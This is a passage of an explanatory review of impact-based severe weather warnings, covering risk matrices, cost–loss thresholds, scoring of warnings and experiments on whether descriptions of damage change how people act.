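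The United States took a different approach after a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. The following year, National Weather Service offices in Kansas and Missouri began adding damage labels to tornado warnings. Most warnings had no label, some had "considerable", and a very few had "catastrophic", which was for a confirmed tornado that threatened exceptional destruction. In 2021 the service added damage labels to thunderstorm warnings. A warning is labeled "considerable" if forecasters expect gusts of at least 70 miles an hour or hail at least 1.75 inches across, and "destructive" if they expect at least 80 miles an hour or 2.75 inches. The "destructive" label also sets off alerts on mobile phones. These thunderstorm labels describe damage, but forecasters choose them using fixed wind and hail thresholds, which are the same over a city and an empty plain.

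Fleming and colleagues' 2015 guidelines for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describe the move to impact-based warnings in stages. A weather service starts with fixed thresholds, then agrees thresholds with the people who use its warnings, then varies them by place and time. Next it bases warnings on expected impact, and finally it forecasts the impacts themselves. Fleming and colleagues consider the final stage highly sophisticated, and in many countries they would leave it to the civil protection agencies. WMO (2022) announced a second part of the guidelines, on putting impact-based warnings into practice. In WMO's *Impact-based forecasting informs anticipatory action*, Cyrille Honoré, a WMO director, credits better warnings with reducing deaths from weather disasters over 50 years. He attributes the unnecessary deaths that remain to a poor understanding of what the weather can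 do.

### From a forecast to a colour

An impact-based warning starts from an ordinary weather forecast that includes probabilities. Forecasters get these by running an ensemble, which is a set of many computer simulations of the atmosphere with slightly different starting conditions, and counting how many produce dangerous weather.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example from December 2023, when Tropical Cyclone Jasper struck the Australian state of Queensland. Of the 51 runs in a European ensemble, 6 predicted more than 415 mm of rain in a day for the city of Cairns, an amount with a 5% chance of occurring there in any given year. That put the probability at about 12%, or 15% after Taggart and Wilke fitted a smooth curve to the runs. The same forecasting centre's single high-resolution run predicted 57 mm, which would not have justified any warning.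 Cairns actually got 370 mm. The example shows that a single run can miss a serious risk, though one storm doesn't prove that ensembles are better.

The forecaster then works out what the weather would do in that place at that time. The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* lists factors to consider, including the season, the hour, the day of the week, the location, how wet the ground is and any local events. Recent weather matters too, because a fairly ordinary gust can damage a building that an earlier storm has weakened. The tables describe four levels of impact for most kinds of weather. For wind, moderate impacts include a few power cuts and difficult driving for high-sided vehicles. Significant impacts include slates coming off roofs and the closure of some exposed bridges, and extreme impacts include whole roofs blown off and long power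 cuts over a wide area. The tables cover only direct effects, so they leave out school closures and staff absences.

Finally, the forecaster places the event in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, and reads off the colour. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, a guide to the daily flood forecast for England and Wales, sets out this version from April 2026:

| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
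|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

Suppose that at half past five on a weekday evening, a storm may drop 40 mm of rain in an hour on a town whose main road runs through a deep underpass. The rain appears in 35 of 50 model runs, so its probability is 70%. The forecaster thinks that if the rain falls, there is an 80% chance it will trap cars in deep water and block travel across the area for hours, which counts as a significant impact. The likelihood of that impact is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. This fits the Flood Forecasting Centre's description of medium likelihood as "probable", and a medium likelihood of significant impact makes the warning amber.

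If the same storm arrived at 3 a.m. on Sunday, the underpass would still flood, but hardly anyone would be driving. The chance of a significant impact if the rain falls might be only 5%, which would make its overall likelihood 3.5%, or very low. A minor impact, such as a flooded road and a short diversion, would still be probable. Both cells are yellow, so the change of hour lowers the warning from amber to yellow.

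If the same 40 mm of rain falls on an empty moor instead, the impact is minimal and the colour is green, however certain the rain is. If it falls on a steep valley with a crowded campsite beside the stream, the impact could be severe. The colour would then be amber at medium likelihood and red if nearly every forecast run showed the storm hitting the valley.

Yellow can mean that a minor flood is probable or that a severe one is possible but not expected, and these call for different preparations. The Flood Forecasting Centre therefore tells its users to look at likelihood and impact as well as colour, and the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* advises people to check which box of the matrix the forecaster has ticked. When warnings overlap on a map, the Met Office ranks them by colour, then impact, then likelihood.

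Until recently, British agencies also labelled their matrices differently. Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales*, explain that storms such as Bert showed the need for consistent messages. In October 2026 the Met Office and the flood agencies adopted a shared matrix. Likelihood now runs from low to very high, with a percentage for each level, and impact runs from minor to extreme. According to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*, the labels also changed because phones sort international alerts by words such as "moderate", not by colour, and had been putting British warnings in the wrong category.

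### How likely must the harm be?

A matrix needs a probability at which each warning begins. The usual way to choose one is the cost–loss rule, which compares the cost of protection with the loss it would prevent.

Suppose protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, and the harm has probability *p*. Someone who protects themselves pays 1 whatever happens. Someone who doesn't will lose 20 with probability *p*, or 20*p* on average. Protection is cheaper on average when 20*p* is greater than 1, which means when *p* is above 5%. For any cost *C* and loss *L*, the rule is to act when

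*p* > *C* / *L*

If protection costs 1 per day and an unprotected event costs 20, protecting on each of 100 days with a 10% risk would cost 100, while never protecting would cost about 10 × 20 = 200. Protecting every day would be the right policy, even though it would be unnecessary on about 90 of those days. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't show that a threshold is too low.

Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, express the rule using the cost of a false alarm, *c*<sub>f</sub>, and the cost of a miss, *c*<sub>m</sub>. The best threshold is *c*<sub>f</sub> / (*c*<sub>f</sub> + *c*<sub>m</sub>). In the example above, a false alarm wastes the 1 spent on protection. A miss costs 19, which is the loss of 20 minus the 1 saved by not buying protection. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), which is again 5%.

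They apply this to an imaginary town on a river:

| River height | What happens | A miss compared with a false alarm | Warn at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 metres | A low causeway floods and traffic has to take a detour | Equally bad | 50% (yellow) |
| Above 4 metres | Low-lying areas flood and the primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% (orange) |
| Above 6 metres | Floodwater isolates a third of the town | 4 times as bad | 20% (red) |

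The worse the flood would be, the less certain the forecaster has to be before issuing a warning. Residents would be consulted on how much worse a missed flood is than a needless evacuation, so the thresholds depend on what people value as well as on hydrology. For example, a town that thought stranding a third of its people was 19 times as bad as evacuating them needlessly would issue a red warning when the chance of such a flood reached 5%.

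The rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, a cost of 1 saves 10 instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 10%. The rule also treats a loss of 20 as exactly 20 times as bad as a loss of 1, although many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they buy insurance. The ratio of cost to loss also varies among those warned. A café owner can take in the outdoor tables for almost nothing and should act on a small probability, while a port that loses a day's income by closing should wait for a higher one. No single colour suits both, which is another reason to publish the likelihood and the impact.

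### Turning the matrix into a forecast that can be scored

Taggart and Wilke found that the usual British risk matrix can give perverse results. For example, it assigns a yellow warning to a severe impact with a very low likelihood, and an earlier description of the Met Office's matrix set no minimum for that lowest level of likelihood. Since there is always some tiny chance of severe weather, a forecaster who took the matrix literally would keep a yellow warning in force all year. In practice, forecasters wait until a hazard has some real likelihood before they issue a warning.

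A less obvious problem arises when each column covers one level of severity and excludes the levels above it. Suppose a yellow warning requires a 10% chance in at least one column. If moderate, severe and extreme rain each have a 9% chance, there is no warning. If moderate rain has an 11% chance and anything worse is impossible, there is a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast is much more threatening, because it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, including an 18% chance of severe or extreme rain.

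Taggart and Wilke solve this by making each column mean "this bad or worse". The forecaster then has to give a likelihood for every column, where a British forecaster ticks a single box, and issues the highest colour among the chosen cells. Their example for Sydney uses the total rainfall over 24 hours:

| Probability | More than 100 mm | More than 150 mm | More than 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (70% or more) | Orange | Red | Red |
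| Likely (40% to 70%) | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| Possible (10% to 40%) | Yellow | Yellow | Orange |
| Unlikely (under 10%) | None | None | None |

In the example, the forecaster gives a 66% chance of more than 100 mm, which is "likely", and rates both higher totals "possible". The first two columns give yellow and the third gives orange, so the forecaster issues an orange warning. A forecaster who had ticked only the most probable impact, in the first column, would have issued a yellow warning.

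Once the forecaster has committed to a likelihood in each column, it is possible to score the forecast against the rain that falls. The matrix has three probability boundaries, at 10%, 40% and 70%. At each boundary in each column, the forecaster has in effect answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chance of more than 100 mm is at least 70%. For a boundary at probability *t*, the penalties are:

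- *t* for a false alarm, when the forecast was at or above the boundary and the event didn't happen
- 1 − *t* for a miss, when the forecast was below the boundary and the event happened
- 0 otherwise

The total is the risk matrix score, and lower is better. Sydney got 136 mm. In the first column, the forecaster was correctly above the 10% and 40% boundaries but was below the 70% one, which adds 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to the score. In each of the other two columns, the forecaster was above the 10% boundary for something that didn't happen, which adds 0.1. The total is 0.5. A forecaster who had rated all three columns "unlikely" would have been below every boundary in the first column, for a total of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8.

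Under these penalties, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Suppose the forecaster believes the true probability is *q*. Going above the boundary risks a false alarm, with an expected penalty of (1 − *q*)*t*. Staying below risks a miss, with an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *t*). The *qt* terms cancel, so going above is better exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. The forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating a risk to be safe or playing it down to avoid complaints. This is the cost–loss rule again, with a penalty of *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss.

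A service can also give more weight to the boundaries that matter most. For the river town, Taggart and Wilke suggest weights of 1, 3 and 10 for the decisions to raise the warning to yellow, orange and red, because a mistake about red means a needless evacuation or stranded residents.

To check that the score ranks forecasters sensibly, they simulated a million days of temperatures and had six invented forecasters issue heat warnings. These are the average scores for five of them:

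| Forecaster | Average score |
|---|---|
| Good information, follows the rules | 0.0658 |
| Same information, warns too readily | 0.0689 |
| Same information, warns too reluctantly | 0.0693 |
| Knows only the seasonal pattern, follows the rules | 0.1882 |
| Knows only the long-term climate, so never warns | 0.4178 |

The ranking is as hoped. In this simulation, having poor information also did far more harm than being somewhat too cautious or too bold. But that result depends on the invented numbers, and a forecaster who strayed further from the rules would have scored worse.

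### Checking a forecast of damage

The Sydney score compares a rainfall forecast with readings from a rain gauge. Taggart and Wilke say the method would work equally well for forecasts of impact if suitable data existed, but their own examples all use measurements of the hazard itself, such as rainfall, river height or wind speed. Even rainfall data can be incomplete. On the day of the Cairns forecast, Taggart and Wilke had 177 usable readings from the region, but too few from one inland area to tell whether the heavy rain forecast there had fallen.

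Damage is much harder to measure, because researchers have to piece it together from sources such as news stories, social media posts and emergency calls. Wyatt and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating bias in impact observation sources* that these records are incomplete and biased. For example, there may be dozens of photographs of a flooded city underpass but none of a flooded farm track.

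Suppose a service issues ten warnings for a city and ten for a rural county, and damage follows six of the warnings in each. If the service records every damaging event in the city but only half of those in the county, the city's warnings will appear to be right 60% of the time and the county's 30%. If it then adjusted its warnings to match those records, it would warn the county too rarely.

Better records wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that a warning can lead people to prevent the damage that was forecast. If the council closes the underpass because of an amber warning, no cars get trapped, and the record looks the same as after a false alarm. Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance of significant damage before each of 100 storms, and 50 of the storms would cause it if nobody acted. If precautions prevent the damage in 20 of those, the records show 30 damaging storms, and the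 forecasters seem to have overstated the risk. Wind forecasts don't have this problem, because closing a bridge doesn't change the wind speed.

The Flood Forecasting Centre forecasts a reasonable worst case, taken from the upper range of what may happen, and warns users that floods will often be less severe. This is sensible for emergency planners, but it means that a mild flood doesn't necessarily show that a severe forecast was wrong.

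According to Taggart and Wilke, the Met Office evaluates its impact-based warnings only subjectively, and a recent attempt to check them more objectively ran into difficulties. The likelihood half of the matrix may be easier to improve. Lattimore and colleagues describe a trial last winter that fed weather ensembles into flood models, partly to make forecasters' judgements of likelihood more objective and consistent. A service can also score the rainfall forecast behind each warning, but this doesn't test its prediction of the damage the rain will cause, which is what makes the warning impact-based.

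### What practitioners reported

*The Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Impact-Based Severe Weather Warning Systems* (Potter and colleagues, 2021) reports what weather, flood and emergency management staff in New Zealand expected from an impact-based warning system. The staff thought it would make warnings more effective and increase communication between agencies. They also thought it would draw more attention to conditions before a storm, such as already soaked ground, and reduce the number of warnings that people perceive as false alarms.

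They also expected burdens. Agencies lacked data on past impacts and on who was exposed or vulnerable, and they didn't know how they would verify the warnings. Someone would have to collect and pass on the extra information, often during an emergency. Forecasters who described damage and gave advice might also intrude on the work of emergency managers. These are opinions, and they don't show whether the public responds better to such warnings. But staff are well placed to judge their own workload, and their worry about verification matches the Met Office's difficulties.

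### Where the numbers remain

Many services still use numerical criteria, alone or alongside impact. Germany's weather service bases its four warning levels on the strength of the hazard. Ireland's considers impact but also publishes fixed values, such as 20 to 30 mm of rain in six hours or less for a yellow warning, according to Netweather. The Met Office issues impact-based warnings for extreme heat but keeps a temperature threshold for declaring a heatwave, so that the media and the public get a consistent message. The software that suggests impact-based warnings to Met Office forecasters also uses weather thresholds to represent levels of impact.

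A threshold can reflect impact quite well if it is chosen for a particular place. In the river town, the causeway floods when the river reaches 3 metres, so a forecaster there can warn about traffic from the river level alone. Such a threshold is quick to apply and easy to check against a gauge. But if the town raises its causeway by a metre, warnings at 3 metres will be false alarms until someone changes the threshold.

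## Do people act more on impact-based warnings?

Weather services that describe the likely damage hope people will take more care than if they had heard only a wind speed. To test this, researchers usually give a random half of the participants a standard warning, which describes only the weather, and the other half an impact-based warning for the same storm, which also describes the damage and disruption to expect. Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers comes from the wording, apart from chance. People who read about the damage in an imaginary storm usually worry more and often say they would do more to protect themselves, but when Swiss researchers ran this test in real storms, the two groups acted alike.

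### Imagined storms

In 2015, 1,364 New Zealanders took an online survey about an imaginary storm with strong winds. Half read an impact-based warning and half read one based on wind speed. According to *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, people who read the impact-based warning felt more threatened and concerned and better understood what the wind could do, but they didn't plan to take more action. In *To act or not to act*, a doctoral thesis on weather warnings, Weyrich (2020) points out that most of the actions on offer were small, such as driving carefully or securing loose objects. People may do these things in any gale, whichever warning they read. Still, fewer people who read the impact-based warning said they would do nothing differently, and more said they would check other sources.

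Experiments on warnings for tornadoes, which call for more drastic action, gave mixed results. In *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings on Shelter in Place* (Casteel, 2017), participants played a factory manager who had to decide whether to send the workers to shelter. They decided at three points while reading one of two versions of a warning. At the first point, both versions contained the same information, and the two groups answered alike. Once the impact-based version had described the damage, its readers became more likely to order everyone to shelter. Both versions advised people to take shelter, so the advice can't explain the difference. All the participants were students, but those training in emergency management answered much like the rest. Casteel presents the result as evidence that the new American warnings lead to more decisions to shelter.

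Perreault and colleagues (2014) compared ordinary tornado warnings with deliberately frightening ones, on television and radio. The frightening versions did not change what people intended to do, and people found the ordinary warnings more credible. Weyrich notes that the frightening versions also mentioned impacts and gave advice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of describing impacts.

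In surveys in 2012 and 2013, Ripberger and colleagues described a hypothetical tornado and randomly varied the predicted damage across six levels. Describing worse damage made people more likely to say they would protect themselves, but only over the lower three levels. A forecaster who has already made people expect serious damage may therefore gain little by predicting total destruction.

Morss and colleagues (2018) compared hurricane messages about the hazard, messages about its impacts and messages designed to frighten. In *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020) list this study among the experiments in which impact information made people feel more threatened and more inclined to protect themselves.

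Some of the American warnings use extreme language, such as telling people that they may die if they stay. In *Exploring protective decision-making in the context of impact-based flood warnings*, Meléndez-Landaverde, Werner and Verkade tested impact information without such language. They recruited 338 European residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about nine imaginary floods, one of which was only an attention check, and took a role in each, such as running a food festival or driving a taxi. In the other eight, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to take a particular precaution, such as cancelling the festival. All participants were given the chance of rain and some advice, and half also read about the likely impacts.

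People who read about the impacts gave higher ratings in all eight scenarios. The difference averaged 1.2 points when the chance of rain was above 50%, and almost 1.7 points for a restaurant owner and a taxi driver who faced a lower chance of rain. By the published statistics, the overall difference was about 0.85 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. This is a large effect, but it is somewhat inflated because averaging each person's answers over eight scenarios removes much of the random variation. The same difference in points would be a smaller fraction of a standard deviation in a single question.

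It is also unclear whether these participants made better decisions. With a 25% chance of rain, restaurant owners who had read only about the hazard rated their likelihood of closing at around 4, compared with nearly 6 for those who had also read about the impacts. By the cost–loss rule, closing makes sense only if it costs less than about a quarter of what the owner would otherwise lose, or even less if rain doesn't always bring the flood. The participants weren't told either amount. Meléndez-Landaverde and colleagues acknowledge that a precaution can prove wasteful, but they measured only whether people would take it.

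### Describing the damage or telling people what to do

Many impact-based warnings also include advice, so an experiment that adds impacts and advice together can't show which one works. Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2018) separated the two. They asked 1,121 people in German-speaking Switzerland to imagine receiving a thunderstorm warning on their phone while hiking. Four equal groups read the same forecast of wind, hail and rain, either alone or with advice, a list of impacts such as flash floods and falling trees, or both. Participants then rated several statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree).

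| Warning | "I know how to change my behaviour" | "I am concerned for my safety" | "I would stop the hike at once" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 3.83 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Weather and advice | 4.17 | 3.54 | 3.95 |
| Weather and impacts | 3.95 | 3.50 | 4.01 |
| Weather, impacts and advice | 4.26 | 3.74 | 4.22 |

(The statements are shortened here.)

Advice did the most to help people understand how to respond. On its own, though, it did little to make them stop, even though it told them not to hike in the mountains. Describing the impacts alone did slightly more. Combining the two worked best, raising the average by 0.36 points, or a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation.

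Weyrich and colleagues conclude that impacts alone are enough to change what people intend to do. The evidence for this is thin. In their follow-up tests, only the warning with both additions differed significantly from the plain one on stopping the hike. The clearer result is that each addition helps when the other is already there. Adding impacts to advice raised the average from 3.95 to 4.22, and adding advice to impacts raised it from 4.01 to 4.22. (The thesis also prints an effect size of 1.31 for the comparison between the plain warning and the other three combined. That would be enormous, but the averages beside it work out at about 0.2.)

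Experts interviewed for the study had worried that longer warnings would overwhelm people or that general advice would make a warning look silly. Neither happened, and people rated the longest warning the clearest and most credible. However, they were answering questions at a computer, and a hiker on a ridge may not read a long warning to the end.

### Real storms

A year later the same research group tested impact-based warnings on people who faced real wind. Between December 2018 and February 2019, the Swiss weather app Wetter-Alarm randomly assigned its users to receive either standard or impact-based wind warnings. Both versions gave the same advice, such as securing loose items and avoiding forests. The impact-based version added a few short phrases about the wind's effects, such as disrupted traffic, damage to some roofs and large falling branches in a severe storm. The warnings linked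 to a survey that stayed open until the storm had passed.

Weyrich and colleagues analysed answers from 2,615 users and compared the actions of the 1,426 who said the warning affected their safety or daily routine. About 61% of this group had already changed or cancelled an activity, another 30% planned to, and 9% changed nothing. Their responses did not differ significantly between the impact-based warning and the other version (*p* = 0.963). If the two versions worked equally well, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 96% of the time.

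The app experiment's sample was large enough to make its null result informative. By a rough calculation, the result rules out an effect of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. In the hiking survey, adding impacts to a warning that already contained advice had an effect of nearly 0.3 standard deviations. The app experiment made the same comparison and should have detected an effect of that size.

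Weyrich and colleagues think the explanation is fear. Someone answering a survey about an imaginary storm can study the text calmly, so extra information can influence the answer. Someone in a real storm acts largely on feeling, and a standard warning may already be frightening enough. They also suggest that a list of specific damage could reduce fear, because it leaves less to the imagination. As evidence for the role of fear, they note that people did more when the storm was severe, and when they read the warning during the storm or in the six hours before it rather than earlier. Both effects were small, accounting for about 1% and 2% of the variation in behaviour.

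The evidence about short notice is weaker than it seems because of how the researchers scored behaviour. They gave 1 for doing nothing, 2 for planning to adapt, 3 for planning to cancel or take other protection, 4 for having adapted and 5 for having cancelled. Someone who reads a warning the evening before and plans to cancel a trip therefore scores 3, while someone who reads it during the storm and drives more slowly scores 4. People with long notice often had no occasion to act yet, so they would tend to score lower even if they were going to do just as much in the end. The researchers also didn't assign notice at random, since it depended on when each user opened the warning.

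The users weren't very frightened either. On a five-point scale of negative feelings such as anxiety, they averaged about 2.1, and even those who answered during the storm averaged only 2.2. Feelings did predict action, but understanding the threat and knowing how to respond predicted it almost as well. Fear may matter more in a tsunami or a fire, where other researchers have found that emotion strongly influences behavior. For wind in Switzerland, a simpler explanation is that the extra phrases contained little that people didn't already know, since most adults can guess that a severe wind brings down branches.

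Weyrich and colleagues list several other limits. Most earlier experiments had tested wording for the highest warning level, which people have the least experience with, but no storm that winter reached it. Users had chosen to install a weather app and answer a survey, so they probably knew more about weather than most people. They also reported their own behaviour, and nobody checked it. The standard version may have been unusually good, because it contained advice, which most European weather services don't include.

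Another weakness is that the analysis left out everyone who said the warning didn't affect them. If describing the damage works mainly by persuading people that a warning concerns them, a comparison among those already persuaded would miss that benefit.

Even with these limits, the experiment casts doubt on the imagined-storm results as a guide to what people do. People who intend to do something are more likely to do it, and researchers have often used this to defend questions about intentions. But it doesn't settle whether a better-worded warning changes behaviour. If everyone exaggerated what they would do by the same amount, the comparison between two warnings would still be sound. But if people read a warning more carefully in a survey than they would on a phone at a bus stop, the survey overstates how much the wording matters.

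In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor, Summers and colleagues also found a gap between worry and action, using a British survey about a severe wind event in 2017. People in areas with an amber warning felt more at risk than those in areas with a yellow one, but they were no more likely to report having acted. Some people had misread the warning map, which could have obscured a real difference, and the survey recorded only whether people had acted, not how much they had done.

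*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008) examined American tornadoes between 1986 and 2002, before forecasters there began adding damage labels to warnings. It estimates that warnings reduced injuries by over 40% for some lengths of notice. Deaths also fell when the notice was up to about 15 minutes, but with longer notice they were higher than with no warning at all. This last result is hard to interpret because the tornadoes that forecasters can see coming from far off may also be the most violent. The injury figures suggest that a standard warning can get people to act, which leaves less room for impact descriptions to improve the response.

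### Severe but unlikely

In the British system of impact-based warnings, an amber warning can mean that moderate disruption is likely or that severe damage is possible but unlikely. Standard warnings don't have this problem. Taylor and colleagues tested whether people treat the two meanings alike by showing warnings for imaginary wind storms to 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber in August 2019. A third saw only a colour, another third also read how likely and severe the impact was, and the rest saw the same text with the risk matrix. People rated their concern from 0 to 100 and rated seven precautions, such as avoiding travel, from 1 (would definitely not do) to 5 (would definitely do).

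| Warning | Concern, text | Concern, text and matrix | Precautions, text | Precautions, text and matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber: likely, moderate impact | 51.4 | 61.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Amber: unlikely, severe impact | 46.4 | 54.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Red: likely, severe impact | 71.2 | 72.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

People worried less about the unlikely storm, planned to do slightly less about it, and trusted the warning slightly less. They also rated its likely impact as less severe than the moderate storm's, although the text described it as more severe. The low likelihood seems to have reduced their estimate of the damage too.

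For the red warning, the format made no difference. People who saw only the word "red" were about as concerned and as ready to act as those who saw the full matrix. For the amber warning of likely, moderate disruption, adding the matrix to the text increased concern and planned precautions, but people who saw only the colour planned almost as much (3.2). People who saw only an amber warning were also more concerned (53.9) than those who read that a severe impact was unlikely, so the text by itself may have reassured some readers.

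A weaker response to an unlikely storm isn't necessarily a mistake. *Research gaps and challenges for impact-based forecasts and warnings*, by Potter, Kox and colleagues, reports that participants in an international series of workshops on impact-based warnings suggested the right first step may be to keep checking the forecast. But a forecaster who issues an amber warning because the damage could be severe shouldn't expect the public to prepare for severe damage. And about a quarter of the people who saw only colours were more worried by yellow than by amber, the higher warning level.

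Londoners were also more concerned by amber warnings than people in Yorkshire and the Humber, and planned more precautions. Earlier British research suggested that northerners may think some warnings matter less in their area because they are used to bad weather. The Met Office already adjusts its warnings for each region, so an amber warning in Yorkshire may mean stronger winds than one in London, but many British people believe the conditions for a warning are the same everywhere.

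### False alarms

People may also stop acting on warnings if too many prove unnecessary. This is hard to study in real weather, because places with many false alarms differ from other places in many ways. LeClerc and Joslyn studied it with a game in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), as described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). The players were 354 psychology students, who took part for course credit and a chance to win money. They ran a company that kept a town's roads free of ice, with a budget of $35,000 a month. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the cost–loss rule, a player should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

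Some players got advice from a computer program that recommended salting when the chance of freezing passed a set level. In one version, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. A rate this high can be reasonable because salting is cheap compared with the penalty, and the game's designers treated it as normal. In a more cautious version, 38 of 56 recommendations (68%) were false alarms.

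Players who got the more cautious advice followed it less often, trusted the forecasts less and earned less. Assuming both groups faced the same nights, the cautious program added 11 recommendations: 9 false alarms and 2 correct ones. Following all 11 would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000 in penalties, so the advice itself was only $1,000 worse. Most of the harm from the extra false alarms could therefore have come from players starting to ignore the rest of the advice.

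LeClerc and Joslyn describe the effect as moderate. Making false alarms slightly rarer than normal didn't improve decisions. Making them very rare made decisions worse, which makes sense because a program that advises action only when freezing is nearly certain will miss freezing nights. Telling players the chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms, and led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. A player who knows the chance was 30% has less reason to feel misled when the night turns out mild.

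*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from another game about costs and losses. Firm recommendations to act lost some of their influence because they implied too much certainty. Probabilities worked better, and forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the benefits of both. Explaining how the risk figures led to a recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the figures. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared the usual American warning, which only outlines the area at risk, with five ways of showing the likelihood of a tornado. People understood the versions with likelihoods better.

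In Taylor and colleagues' survey, people planned to do less when they learned that severe damage was unlikely. This can be consistent with the results of these games, because the survey measured how much people planned to do about one storm, while LeClerc and Joslyn measured how well people decided over many nights. Someone who skips an expensive precaution against a very unlikely storm may be deciding well. Giving the probability is therefore a good idea if the aim is sensible decisions over many warnings, but it may not suit a forecaster who wants everyone to react to a particular one.

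The effect may not be as strong outside a game. The students saw dozens of recommendations in a short time, and each false alarm immediately cost them play money. Most people get a few warnings a year, often can't tell whether a warning was false, and may not remember the last one.

### What recent research adds

*Effective public health messaging for adverse weather events* (Iacopini, Junge and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad review, written to help Scotland's public health agency. It covers 32 studies of heat, cold, floods and drought. Only three of them, all about heat, tested whether a message aimed at vulnerable people changed what they did. None of the 32 measured a message's effect on deaths.

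The three heat studies had encouraging results. In Australia, researchers gave an information pack to a randomly chosen half of a group of older people before a heatwave, and that half protected themselves more and reported less heat stress. In Canada, researchers randomly chose which of 1,328 vulnerable people would get automated phone calls that warned of hot spells and gave advice. People who got the calls took more of the recommended precautions. Women who got them, especially those with chronic illnesses, used health services less, but heat-related illness didn't fall. In Japan, people who were given bottled water with a heat warning drank more often and cooled themselves more than people who got only the warning, though they didn't know any more about the dangers of heat. The researchers suggest that the bottle served as a reminder and made the advice easy to follow.

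These three studies are better evidence of behaviour than most of the impact-based experiments, because people faced real heat. But none of them compared describing impacts with describing the weather. They support giving advice and practical help, which fits the hiking survey, where people best understood how to respond when the warning included instructions.

Ordinary public campaigns had less consistent results. In two surveys, 54% and 43% of people who had heard heat advice said they had changed their behaviour. After a 2013 heatwave in England, about 27% of people aged 75 or over and about 26% of adults in poor health said they had, although both groups are at high risk. These figures rely on people's memories, and without a comparison group they can't show what people would have done without the advice.

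Iacopini and colleagues found that people are most likely to act when they believe a precaution works and that they can carry it out. Fear has little effect unless people also feel able to respond. An old person who knows that heat is dangerous may still have no cool room to go to. More knowledge of the danger doesn't reliably lead to more action, as the New Zealand wind survey also found.

Other recent work mostly confirms how little researchers know. Over 350 people from 52 countries registered for workshops that Potter, Kox and colleagues ran in 2022. Participants generally believed that impact-based warnings work better than standard ones, but the 2025 report lists quantifying their value as an unsolved problem, and participants didn't agree on what would count as success. *Creating effective flood warnings*, a review published by a UN disaster website, identifies 21 elements of a flood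 warning, with evidence of varying strength that each one helps. It also notes a shortage of research on spoken warnings and text messages. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems* announces a systematic review of whether early warning systems work, because nobody has yet brought all the evidence together.

None of this confirms or overturns the Swiss result. To do either, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with more dangerous storms, fuller descriptions of damage and people who haven't chosen to install a weather app.

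### When to warn

Almost all of these experiments test how to word a warning, not whether a weather service should use expected impact to decide when to issue one. In the New Zealand, flood, hiking and app experiments, both groups got a warning for the same storm, and participants never faced a storm for which only one method would have produced a warning. The choice between the methods matters mainly for such storms, as when moderately heavy rain falls during rush hour or very heavy rain falls on an empty moor.

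LeClerc and Joslyn varied when people got advice, but only by changing how likely freezing had to be before advice was given. The harm from a freezing night was always $5,000. The British survey of the 2017 storm compared people under different warning levels, but all the warnings came from an impact-based system.

To test the trigger itself, a weather service could randomly split 40 towns into two equal groups. One group would get warnings when rain is expected to pass a fixed amount, and the other when the expected disruption is serious enough. All the warnings would use the same wording. After a few years, researchers would compare the total harm in each group, including harm from storms that nobody warned about, and the cost of unnecessary precautions. They wouldn't need to judge whether each warning was right, which is difficult when a warning has led people to prevent the damage. If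 one group suffered less harm at a similar cost, its trigger would be the better one.

Such a trial would be slow because serious storms are rare in any one town. People in neighbouring towns would also hear each other's warnings on the radio, and officials might hesitate to hold back a warning that the other method would have produced. Some workshop participants suggested comparing losses under today's warnings with losses in earlier storms, but they recognised that buildings, forecasts and storms have changed too.

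Until someone runs a test of this kind, the Swiss experiment is only weak evidence against impact-based triggers. Even if people act just as readily on a plain warning, a service could still use expected impact to decide when and where to warn, then send a short message with the forecast and some advice. The benefit would come from reaching the people in danger before the storm arrives, and an experiment in which everyone gets a warning can't measure that.

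## Why do correct warnings fail, and does agreeing actions in advance help?

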